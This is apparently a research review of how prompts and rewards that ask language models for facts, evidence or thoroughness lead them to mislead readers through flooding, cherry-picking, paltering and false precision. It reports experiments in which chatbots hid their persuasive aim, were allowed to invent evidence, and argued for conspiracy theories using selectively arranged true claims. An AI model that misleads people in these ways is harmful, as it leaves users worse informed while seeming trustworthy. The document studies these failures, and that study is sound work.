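# When instructions to be factual, thorough or well-evidenced make language models mislead

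## What the problem is and what would show it

People often ask language models to be factual, accurate and thorough, and to give evidence and exact numbers. An epistemic instruction is any prompt line, specification clause or training reward that asks for one of these qualities. Some of these instructions work as intended, but others produce answers that leave readers worse informed than a plainer answer would have. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports large experiments in which the methods that made chatbots more persuasive, including a prompt for facts and evidence, also made their claims less accurate.

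In an invented case, a healthy 30-year-old asks a model whether a herbal supplement would help with sleep. Researchers have run five small trials of it, all on people over 60 with diagnosed insomnia. In two, people taking the supplement fell asleep 6 and 14 minutes sooner than those taking a placebo. The other three found no measurable difference. A good answer would say in three sentences that the supplement might help some older people with insomnia a little, that most trials found no measurable difference, and that nobody has tested it on people like the user.

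With the added instruction "give lots of evidence", the model writes thirty true statements about receptor chemistry, experiments on mice, centuries of traditional use and the two favourable trials. This is flooding, which means giving more claims than a reader can check or weigh. Hackenburg and colleagues measure the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, which they call information density. The answer also leaves out the three trials that found no effect. This is cherry-picking, which means presenting the evidence for one side and omitting evidence that would change the conclusion.

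Under "be thorough" the model does mention all five trials, below the dosage table and the safety notes. It adds that in one trial the people who took the supplement slept better at the end than at the start. This is true, but the people who took the placebo also slept better. The model is paltering, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, treat this as a distinct form of deception, different from passively leaving something out and from stating a falsehood. The model then concludes that "clinical trials show that the supplement helps people fall asleep". The trials covered only insomniacs over 60, so applying the result to everyone is overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding more broadly than its source does.

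False precision is stating a number, range or confidence level more exactly than the evidence allows. For example, a model told to "give an exact figure" tells a 30-year-old without insomnia, "you would fall asleep 10 minutes sooner". Ten is the average of two trial results, 6 and 14 minutes, and leaves out three null trials. Counting those as zeros lowers the average to 4. Neither average describes this user, and the evidence doesn't support giving them any number.

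The categories overlap, and one answer can show all five. None of them requires a motive. Rogers and colleagues studied negotiators, who may well mislead deliberately, but *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's output as deceptive if it systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever process produced it. That convention also suits epistemic instructions, because it lets us assess the model's list of mouse experiments without having to show what the model intended.

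### How an instruction reaches a model

The user may have typed "give lots of evidence" into the conversation. The instruction is then part of the user prompt, and the user at least knows about it. It may instead be in the system prompt, the text that a developer or operator places before the conversation to direct the model. For example, Lawfare quotes a line from the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that directs the model to leave out bullet points and bold type when the person asks for that. Anthropic publishes these prompts, but other laboratories keep theirs private, so the user may have no way of learning that an operator asked for lots of evidence.

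A model specification is a developer's published description of how its models should behave, used both to train them and to judge the result. Anthropic's is a long essay, and Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI's alignment blog also describes 596 short test conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Spec, each with a rubric explaining what compliance means. The rubric therefore has to preserve the meaning of a clause calling for accuracy or thoroughness, because a grader will reward whatever the rubric describes.

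Instructions from these sources can conflict, and developers rank them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which ones apply. In the same document, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise covers only intentional compromise, but an operator who asks for lots of evidence usually does so in good faith.

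The last channel, training reward, involves no words addressed to the model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and adjust it to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Often they first train a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings, and use its scores in place of the raters' own. A reward model can also be used to choose among the first model's replies without changing that model. In one arrangement that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. If raters like answers that look well supported, a reward based on their ratings can act like an unwritten instruction to "give lots of evidence", and a model may learn to make its answers look well supported more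 readily than it learns to support them.

### True claims, misleading answers, misled readers

Accuracy can mean three different things, and the supplement answers pass on one of them while failing on the others.

Claim-level accuracy is the share of an answer's individual claims that are true. The thirty-statement answer scores 30 out of 30. Answer-level accuracy is whether the impression left by the whole answer matches the evidence. The same answer fails on this measure because it gives the impression of a well-tested remedy, when most of the trials found no effect and none involved anyone of the user's age. An answer's effect on beliefs also depends on the reader. A pharmacist might notice that a third of the statements are about mice and remain unpersuaded, while the 30-year-old might buy the supplement. To measure this effect, researchers have to ask people what they believe before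 and after reading, or compare them with people who read something else, and then check the beliefs against the evidence.

Checking each claim in an answer separately can miss that the answer as a whole is misleading. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of television episodes and books into events and had a model retell the same events in a different order. In their example, a man is violent, the couple break up, and the woman later goes out with someone else. If the outing is told first, it seems to have provoked the violence. They built 1,303 sets of faithful and rearranged summaries and measured how often automatic checkers scored the faithful one higher. Chance would give 50%. FactScore, which breaks a text into single facts and verifies each, reached 50.5%. Three checkers that work sentence by sentence all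 stayed below 57%. The best result was still poor, at 64.2%, and came from a model that judged the text as a whole.

These texts were built to defeat checkers, so the result can't be used to estimate how often models mislead in this way unprompted. It does show that an answer can get a high claim-level score and still be misleading. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) makes a related distinction between what a body of evidence establishes as a whole and what any one accurate post in it establishes.

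Most tests still check only individual claims. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found that all of them test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. Three touch on statements that are technically true but still mislead, which the survey calls pragmatic distortion, and none makes it the main focus. A model could answer the sleep question badly and still score well on nearly all of these benchmarks.

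### Hallucination and flattery

Two better-known failures can produce much the same output as this one. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The same sentence could arise in three ways. The model may have lacked the information and produced something plausible. It may have had mixed evidence but agreed with what the user seemed to believe, because training had rewarded agreement. Or the claim may have served some objective, such as keeping the user engaged.

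Plausible invention is hallucination, and in its simplest form it involves a false claim, such as citing a trial that does not exist or misreporting what a real one found. Flooding, cherry-picking and paltering can mislead without a false claim. But the two kinds of failure can overlap. A model that has run out of real studies may invent some to satisfy "give lots of evidence", in which case the instruction has caused the hallucination. Such cases fall within this report's subject because the inventions become more frequent when the instruction is present.

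Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, depends on the user's opinion or standing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several studies in which models became more sycophantic when users sounded more certain or claimed more authority. The 30-year-old asked an open question and gave the model no opinion to flatter. An experimenter can separate sycophancy from the effect of the instruction by holding the user's stated view fixed while changing the instruction, then doing the reverse. The two may well occur together, since a user who believes in the supplement and asks for lots of evidence has given the model both a conclusion and permission to argue for it.

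### What counts as evidence

A bad answer given under a virtuous instruction proves very little. The model might have answered just as badly with no instruction, or worse. The minimum is a paired-prompt test: run the same model on the same task with and without the one instruction, and compare. If ψ is some measure of how misleading an answer is, the effect of the instruction is

D = ψ(answer with the instruction) − ψ(answer without it),

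averaged over many tasks. A positive D means that the instruction did harm, and a negative D that it helped.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) carefully tested this design, although the instruction it varied was a goal rather than an epistemic virtue such as thoroughness. In each of its 160 scenarios, someone faces a decision, with three true facts in favour and three against. Each of 12 model set-ups summarised the facts twice, from the same user message with the facts in the same order. One system prompt asked for a neutral summary, and the other gave the model an institutional role and an aim, such as raising enrolment in an insurance plan.

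The models hardly dropped any facts. They included 99.6% of the unfavourable ones under the neutral prompt and 98.5% under the goal. But under the goal, favourable facts tended to appear earlier, significantly so for 11 of the 12 set-ups, and the wording tilted towards the goal for all 12. In the insurance case, an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover out-of-network care except in listed emergencies became an "emergency safety net". Counting facts would have revealed almost nothing wrong with either summary. Measuring the tilt requires comparison with the neutral version.

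In their check with people, two annotators read 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They picked the goal-driven summary as more favourable than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 with the lowest. But the annotators had all six facts and were judging answer-level accuracy. A family with only the summary might have formed quite different beliefs.

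Even a paired test can mislead if more than the instruction changes. The neutral prompt in JANUS told the model to use only the facts provided, and the goal prompt did not, so Giannouris and colleagues also tested what happens without that sentence. Results can also depend on how the instruction is worded. *Pushback in a Haystack* includes tests of alternative phrasings because prompt design can affect a model's behaviour. A result that holds for "be thorough" but disappears for "be comprehensive" would be weak evidence about thoroughness. If "be thorough" triples the length of an answer and the errors rise with it, a third run that asks only for a longer answer can show whether the request for thoroughness had any effect beyond adding length.

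It is easy to test a model with and without an instruction in its prompt, because anyone can delete the instruction. Testing the effect of a specification or reward is much harder, because it has already shaped the trained model, and a clean comparison needs a second model trained without it. This difference explains much of the unevenness in the evidence.

Experiments with human readers can show that an instruction changed what people believe, but judging whether it left them worse informed requires a sound account of the evidence to compare their beliefs with. Prompt comparisons easily isolate the effect of wording, but they measure only text, so any harm to readers has to be inferred. Case reports establish that a failure occurred in a product people were using. They can seldom settle the cause, because there is rarely a matching run without the instruction. Training experiments can trace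 a habit to a particular reward, though the same reward may act differently on another model or alongside other training. Theory gives reasons to expect the failure in some places and not others, without establishing how common it is. A specification is good evidence of what a developer asked for, but not of what the model does. Evaluations can show how often a model fails on the measures their designers chose, but will miss a failure that none of those measures covers.

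## Experiments with readers: asking a persuading chatbot for facts

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of British adults discuss politics with chatbots meant to change their minds. They randomly varied the chatbots' instructions, and one version told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence. The study, published in *Science* in December 2025, is therefore a very large paired-prompt test with human readers, though an imperfect one, because none of the chatbots arguing about politics was meant simply to inform.

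### How the experiments worked

The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Each participant answered three questions about one of 707 policies, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public spaces. The policies included positions from both left and right. The answers gave a score from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). The participant then talked with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, which took nine minutes on average, and answered the same questions again.

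Most people in the comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as dogs or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final scores on the 100-point scale.

The researchers instructed every persuading model in these conversations to argue for a given position, treat persuasion as its "primary goal" and hide that goal from the user. They then added one of eight strategies at random. The basic one was "be as persuasive as you can". Others had the model tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point to what other people think, listen at length before arguing, argue like a professional debater, or mix strategies freely.

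The eighth was the information prompt, which casts the model as a canvasser who specialises in "information-based persuasion" and tells it to "lead with the most compelling evidence, information, data points and research findings". It also tells the model to "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of", "cite specific studies and expert opinions", and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. It ends with a reminder to give "new, relevant information presented clearly and authoritatively".

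This prompt doesn't instruct the model to make sure its claims are true or to mention opposing evidence. The request for novelty may also do some harm, since obscure facts are harder for a model to get right and for a reader to check.

### More claims, and a smaller share of them accurate

The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight. Averaged across the experiments, it moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The next best, the mixture of strategies, beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Listening first and appealing to moral values both did worse than the basic prompt. A month after the first experiment, people who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, still showed between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect.

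Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim from the conversations, 466,769 in total. A version of the same model with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and they counted anything above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81% of all the claims were accurate, but the share was lower under the information prompt for every leading model they examined separately. In the table, each pair of figures gives the average under the other seven prompts, then the average under the information prompt. The estimates of inaccurate claims come from multiplying the two columns before them.

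| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Inaccurate claims (estimate) | Persuasive effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (experiment 2) | 2.8 → 11.6 | 82% → 73% | 0.5 → 3.1 | 8.2 → 9.9 |
| GPT-4.5 (experiment 2) | 8.0 → 21.2 | 70% → 56% | 2.3 → 9.4 | 11.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (experiment 3) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 0.3 → 1.7 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 (experiment 3) | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 1.5 → 6.2 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
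| GPT-4o, March 2025 (experiment 3) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 2.0 → 10.5 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 (experiment 3) | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 3.5 → 19.4 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the calculation is

other prompts: 9.4 × (1 − 0.783) ≈ 2.0 inaccurate claims

information prompt: 27.8 × (1 − 0.621) ≈ 10.5 inaccurate claims.

The paper's main text gives only bounds for the two counts, fewer than 10 claims and more than 25, which lead to much the same estimate, with about 2 inaccurate claims rising to 9 or 10. These figures are illustrative, because multiplying two averages doesn't give the true average number of errors. The accuracy percentages are averages over conversations, so a chat with two claims counts as much as a chat with forty, and chats with no claims are excluded. If the conversations with the most claims were also the least accurate, the real number of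 errors would be higher.

The percentages alone understate the change, because the number of claims and the error rate both rose. The accuracy of the March GPT-4o fell by about a fifth, while its inaccurate claims increased fivefold. By the same calculation, accurate claims also rose, from about 7 per conversation to 17. A reader who could tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones would have benefited. But nearly half of the claims that the instruction added were wrong, perhaps because the model had already used the facts it was most likely to get right.

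In the third experiment, the models that added the most claims also lost the most accuracy. The older GPT-4o added 8 claims and lost 5 percentage points, while xAI's Grok-3 added 22 and lost 28, which left most of its claims inaccurate. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the same instruction can affect one model much more than another.

The comparison calls for some caution because the baseline is the average accuracy of the seven other strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, rather than the accuracy of the same prompt without the request for facts. Accuracy also varied between experiments. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt scored 56% in the second experiment and 72% in the third, on the same pool of issues. In both experiments, accuracy was lower with the information prompt than with the other prompts, so that difference is more dependable than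 the individual scores.

### Does the number of claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that information density explains much of why some chatbots were more persuasive than others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with the developers' own training.

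The correlation is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, and there are exceptions. In the third experiment, the prompt about what other people think produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but was slightly less persuasive. In the first set of conversations, the debate prompt was more persuasive than the information prompt despite producing fewer claims. Additional claims may also have diminishing returns. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced about 17 more claims than the basic prompt, which produced 4. At 0.30 points per claim, the increase should have been about 5 points, but it was 2.8.

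A prompt also changes more than the number of claims. A model told to cite studies may sound more confident or more expert, and either could persuade people by itself, so it would be better to change the quantity of information directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment close to this, in which limiting the AI's throughput eliminated its advantage over expert human persuaders. People rated the limited version lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but their other ratings, such as empathy and enjoyment, did not fall. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did better. So the density of claims seems to matter in persuasion generally, and chatbots have an advantage because they can produce claims much faster than people can.

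Readers took the extra claims as a sign that they were learning. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, with "I feel like I learned a lot". The average was 71 for the March GPT-4o under the other prompts and 80 under the information prompt. It rose from 66 to 75 for Grok-3, even though fewer than half of Grok-3's claims under the information prompt were accurate. A developer who judged the information prompt by user ratings would conclude that it had worked.

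### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The models might have persuaded more because they said false things, since invented statistics can be more striking than real ones. Or the errors might have been a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested these explanations in two ways.

In the second experiment, the researchers told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

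This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model fabricated. About 73% of its claims were still accurate. A test with a much larger difference in accuracy would be better evidence of whether lies persuade. Remarkably, GPT-4.5 was less accurate in the same experiment, with only 56% of its claims accurate, even though it was instructed to use facts and evidence.

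The second test was a regression across all the randomised conditions, which predicted persuasion from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, and each additional inaccurate one with 0.30 points less than that, or almost no gain. None of the experiments showed a significant benefit from false claims once the total was held fixed. The researchers didn't randomise falsehood here, so other differences between conditions could affect the estimates. For example, very small models made many of the false claims in the first set of conversations and may have argued badly in other ways, which could help explain why false claims appear to greatly reduce persuasion there.

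David Rand, one of the researchers, gives the same reading in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". On this account, the model needs many claims to persuade, and some of them turn out to be false. The false claims seem to contribute very little to persuasion, so there is some hope for a truth constraint, an instruction to argue the case using only accurate claims. It also means an operator who tracks only persuasion will get no warning about false claims.

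### Training chatbots to persuade

The same link between claims and errors appeared without a request for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to pick their chatbots' replies, and did not instruct it to prefer facts. On two Llama models, using it raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added 1.2 claims per conversation, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller model gained more, becoming 51% more persuasive.

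Fine-tuning had a different effect. The researchers trained the Llama models further on 9,270 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment, so that the models would imitate them. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the models made an average of 0.4 more claims per conversation. Persuasion hardly changed. So a small increase in the number of claims doesn't have to lower accuracy. Accuracy may have risen because GPT-4o had produced many of the dialogues, and the Llama models picked up some of its accuracy by copying them.

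The reward model also did less harm on more advanced models. In the third experiment, it raised persuasion by 0.8 points on four versions of GPT and Grok, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

OpenAI's own training seems to have made a much larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, so the comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible.

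Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information about the user. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. A conversation would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Multiplying as before, that is roughly 7 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 1.

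### A model as the fact-checker

All these accuracy figures depend on a language model's judgement. To test that judgement, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to check 198 of the chatbots' messages. The model's accuracy scores correlated with the average of the professionals' scores at 0.84, and its counts of claims correlated with theirs at 0.87. The two professionals' accuracy scores correlated less strongly with each other, at 0.67. By that measure, the model did about as well as a third professional could be expected to do.

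However, the validation covered a rather favourable case. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, which was one of the more accurate models and made relatively few claims. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly across the accuracy scale, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would. The correlation shows that the checker and the professionals ranked messages similarly, but it would be just as high if the checker scored every claim ten points too low.

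A constant bias of that kind would mostly cancel out when the two prompts are compared. A bias that depends on the type of claim would be more serious. The information prompt asks for facts that the user is unlikely to know, and a checker may give a low score to a true but obscure claim when a web search finds nothing to support it. This could explain some of the fall in accuracy, but probably not all of it, because the fall varied so much between models given the same prompt. The cut-off of 50 doesn't explain the fall either, since the March GPT-4o's average score on the full scale also fell, from 73 to 59.

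The method also measures only claim-level accuracy, so a chatbot could have scored 100% while telling the user only one side.

### Voters and real candidates

Some of the same researchers also tested chatbots on elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the election experiments, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates over three to five rounds of conversation. Preferences shifted more than researchers usually find with political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

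Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai link this difference to "imbalances in what the models 'know'" in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). They point out that it occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The accuracy of a model's facts may depend on the conclusion it has to defend, a difference that the British averages can't show. If a model has plenty of well-documented material for one candidate and less for the other, a request for evidence will produce more errors when it argues for the candidate with less. Two voters who trust the same model equally could then receive information of quite different quality, depending on which candidate it was promoting.

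The participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas the models in the British experiments were instructed to conceal that they were trying to persuade.

### Newer models, and readers who see the instruction

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 all date from spring 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the same information prompt to a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They recruited 1,500 British adults and used 60 of the original policy issues. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points from before the conversation to after it.

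The prompt therefore still produces a persuasive chatbot, but the 12.6-point figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues because persuasion had worked well on them before, and they measured change over time rather than a difference from people who had talked about something else. Every participant also talked to a chatbot with the same prompt, so the experiment can't show how much the request for facts contributed.

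The experiment varied how much people knew about the chatbot. One group saw a label identifying it as AI, which made no meaningful difference. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group had realised it was AI anyway. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, the plan to persuade with facts and evidence, and the order to hide its purpose. In that group the shift was half as large, at 6.3 points, and people argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

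So readers discount a stream of evidence when they know why they are getting it. But they learned the chatbot's goal, method and concealment all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each. Someone who learned only that a chatbot had instructions to use lots of evidence might well trust it more. Even with all three disclosed, the chatbot still moved opinion half as much as it did without the disclosure.

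*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared a plain prompt with an information-based one across several models, on immigration and the minimum wage. The advantage of the information prompt depended on the model, which is a reason not to apply the 27% figure to current systems. Some of them may already use plenty of facts when the prompt doesn't mention them, so adding "use facts" would change little.

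### Every chatbot had a side

The most important limit on all this evidence is that the chatbots were assigned a position to defend in advance. In the British experiments, even the basic prompt told the model to persuade. A full test would need four versions of the chatbot: one that persuades and one that informs, each with and without the request for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran only the two that persuade, so their results show the effect of "use facts" only when the chatbot is arguing for a fixed position.

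A neutral assistant might make fewer errors than a persuading chatbot. It could use the strongest evidence from either side, so it would have more good material to draw on before resorting to doubtful claims. It could also say that the evidence is thin, which a persuading chatbot can't easily do. But a request for many new and specific facts could exhaust a model's reliable information about a subject, whether or not it is arguing for a side. If that is the main cause of the errors, they should appear in neutral answers too. The experiments can't show which explanation is right.

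The experiments also did not measure whether people ended up worse informed. Participants reported how much they supported a policy, and there is no correct level of support for facial recognition or lower taxes. Someone could move ten points for good reasons. The case for harm combines separate findings: people received several times as many false claims, felt they had learned more, and changed their opinions more. A quiz afterwards on the facts of the issue, including facts the chatbot had left out, would have been a more direct test.

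People outside political campaigns also give models fixed conclusions to support. A manager who asks for data to support a decision the company has already made puts the model in much the same position as the canvasser in these experiments, though the manager is unlikely to think of the request as a persuasion prompt.

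## Experiments with readers: telling a persuading chatbot to be truthful

The information prompt in the British experiments called for facts but did not require them to be true. A truth constraint adds that requirement without changing the chatbot's goal. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested one on a harder case, a chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories. With the constraint, the chatbot made far fewer false claims and its effect on belief fell by more than half, but people still believed the theories more after talking to it than before.

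### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The four studies had 3,996 American participants in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept people whose rating fell between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages and then rated the theory again.

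Popular choices included the Kennedy assassination, 9/11 as an inside job, covid-19 and election fraud. The evidence on most such theories clearly favours one side, so a rise in belief usually means that a participant has become worse informed, which is not true of a change of opinion on the British policy questions. The measure is imperfect because participants chose their own theories and some conspiracies have been real.

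The first study used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. This model raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one, and the difference in size could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, argued for the theories just as readily and nearly as effectively. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one.

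In both studies, people thought the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy theory gave them more new information and better arguments than the one that argued against it. They rated the two as about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after they talked to the one promoting the theory.

### What the truth constraint improved

The constraint was a short passage in the system prompt of ordinary GPT-4o. It told the model to provide "strong, specific evidence" without lying or making any up, and to use only accurate and truthful arguments, even if the conspiracy it was arguing for "did not actually occur". The passage set two aims, accuracy and successful persuasion. The chatbots arguing against the theories were given the same passage.

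The table compares this study, which had 818 participants, with the earlier one that used ordinary GPT-4o.

| Measure | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of claims when arguing for a theory (0–100) | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Clearly false claims when arguing for a theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief when arguing for a theory, points | 11.9 | 4.55 |
| Fall in belief when arguing against a theory, points | 12.9 | 10.98 |

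Telling the chatbots to be truthful cut the rise in belief by about 60% when they argued for the theories, while those arguing against the theories were roughly as persuasive as before. In a conversation of average length, which contained about 40 claims, the number of clearly false claims would fall from about nine to about two.

As in the British experiments, language models checked the facts. GPT-4 listed the factual claims in each reply, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, scored each one. An earlier version of the paper gave the two accuracy averages as 77 and 90, so the exact levels deserve little weight, but the improvement is large in both versions.

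Asking for truth therefore had the opposite effect on accuracy from asking for facts. The truth constraint also called for strong and specific evidence, so requesting evidence doesn't have to lower accuracy if the same prompt clearly forbids making things up.

The model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to, and some of the benefit came from these conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of them and found that the model often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, at least as much as when the model was told to argue against the theory.

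This makes the overall average look better than the typical conversation. If x is the average change in belief when the model did argue for the theory, then

0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

and x is about 7.8 points. That is roughly two-thirds of the 11.9-point rise without the constraint. By this calculation, a little under half of the overall improvement came from the model changing sides, and the rest from its arguments becoming less persuasive.

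The model may have changed sides on the theories that were hardest to support honestly, which would make the remaining conversations unrepresentative. To address this, Costello and colleagues generated the replies the model would have given if assigned the opposite side, then compared only the topics on which it would argue either way. On those topics, the truth still had an advantage, though perhaps a small one. Arguing against the theory was 3.2 points more effective than arguing for it (95% interval 0.2 to 6.1).

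### Misleading people with accurate claims

The chatbot didn't need many false claims to be persuasive. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each study, Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 9.7 points with ordinary GPT-4o and 8.2 points with GPT-4o under the truth constraint.

The researchers conclude that the model was probably paltering. It could no longer make up evidence, but it could still emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put true statements next to each other so that they implied something false.

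A chatbot could use only true statements to argue that NASA staged the Moon landings. It could say that the agency seems to have erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, that the flag has ripples although the Moon has no wind, and that the US government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. But television stations kept recordings of the broadcast, the flag hung from a horizontal rod, and wanting to reach the Moon first is not evidence of faking a landing. Someone who hears only the first three facts might well become more suspicious.

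A fact-checker who takes these statements one at a time will pass all of them. The false claim, that NASA staged the landings, may not be among them if the chatbot leaves the reader to infer it. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has only one suitable candidate. He tells the candidate, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. She will probably conclude that he has other good options, though he never says so.

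Sonar Pro also scored each claim separately. In the earlier version of the paper, chatbots with the truth constraint scored 90 when arguing for the theories and 91 when arguing against them. Because the two groups defended opposite conclusions about the same kinds of theories, readers can learn very little from these scores about which conclusion the evidence supports.

People mislead each other in this way too. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand on Facebook posts about covid-19 vaccines. They estimated that posts flagged as false by fact-checkers had 46 times less impact than unflagged posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines. This compares total impact, which depends on how many people saw each kind of post as well as how persuasive it was. Some of the unflagged posts were accurate stories about a healthy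 young person who died after vaccination, which can mislead readers because they don't show how rare such deaths are.

The evidence that GPT-4o paltered is indirect. Costello and colleagues infer it from the combination of accurate claims and rising belief, which could have other explanations. About two clearly false claims per conversation remained, and these could account for some of the persuasion. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. An honest chatbot also has more true evidence to cite for a theory with a real cover-up behind it, and people may be right to believe such a theory somewhat more. Accuracy varied by topic, which could help explain why the most accurate conversations with the truth constraint were more persuasive than the average one.

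A more direct test would give reviewers the important evidence on each theory and have them mark what the chatbot left out. It would also ask participants what they concluded from particular statements. Their answers could show whether they had only learned that the tapes were erased or had also come to think that NASA erased them to hide a hoax.

### How much of the change was due to the constraint?

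The comparison in the table is weaker than an ordinary paired-prompt test. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot arguing for or against a theory. But they recruited the participants for the chatbots with and without the truth constraint separately, at different times. The samples differed in age, with group averages ranging from 47 to 59. The researchers also didn't preregister the truth-constraint study separately, and they label it exploratory. After seeing the results, they decided to analyze the conversations in which the model changed sides.

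With the truth-constrained chatbot, arguing for the theories had a much smaller effect than before, while arguing against them had about the same effect. This suggests that these participants weren't simply harder to persuade, since that should have reduced both effects. A difference between samples could explain the result only if it made people more resistant to arguments for the theories but not to arguments against them.

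A more serious problem is that the first study's system prompt explicitly permitted the model to lie and invent evidence, and the prompts for ordinary GPT-4o mirrored it as closely as possible. The truth constraint therefore replaced permission to lie with a ban on lying. Some of the improvement may have come from removing the permission, so an operator who adds "use only accurate claims" to a prompt that never invited lies could see a smaller benefit. Testing a prompt with neither the permission nor the ban would show how much smaller the benefit is.

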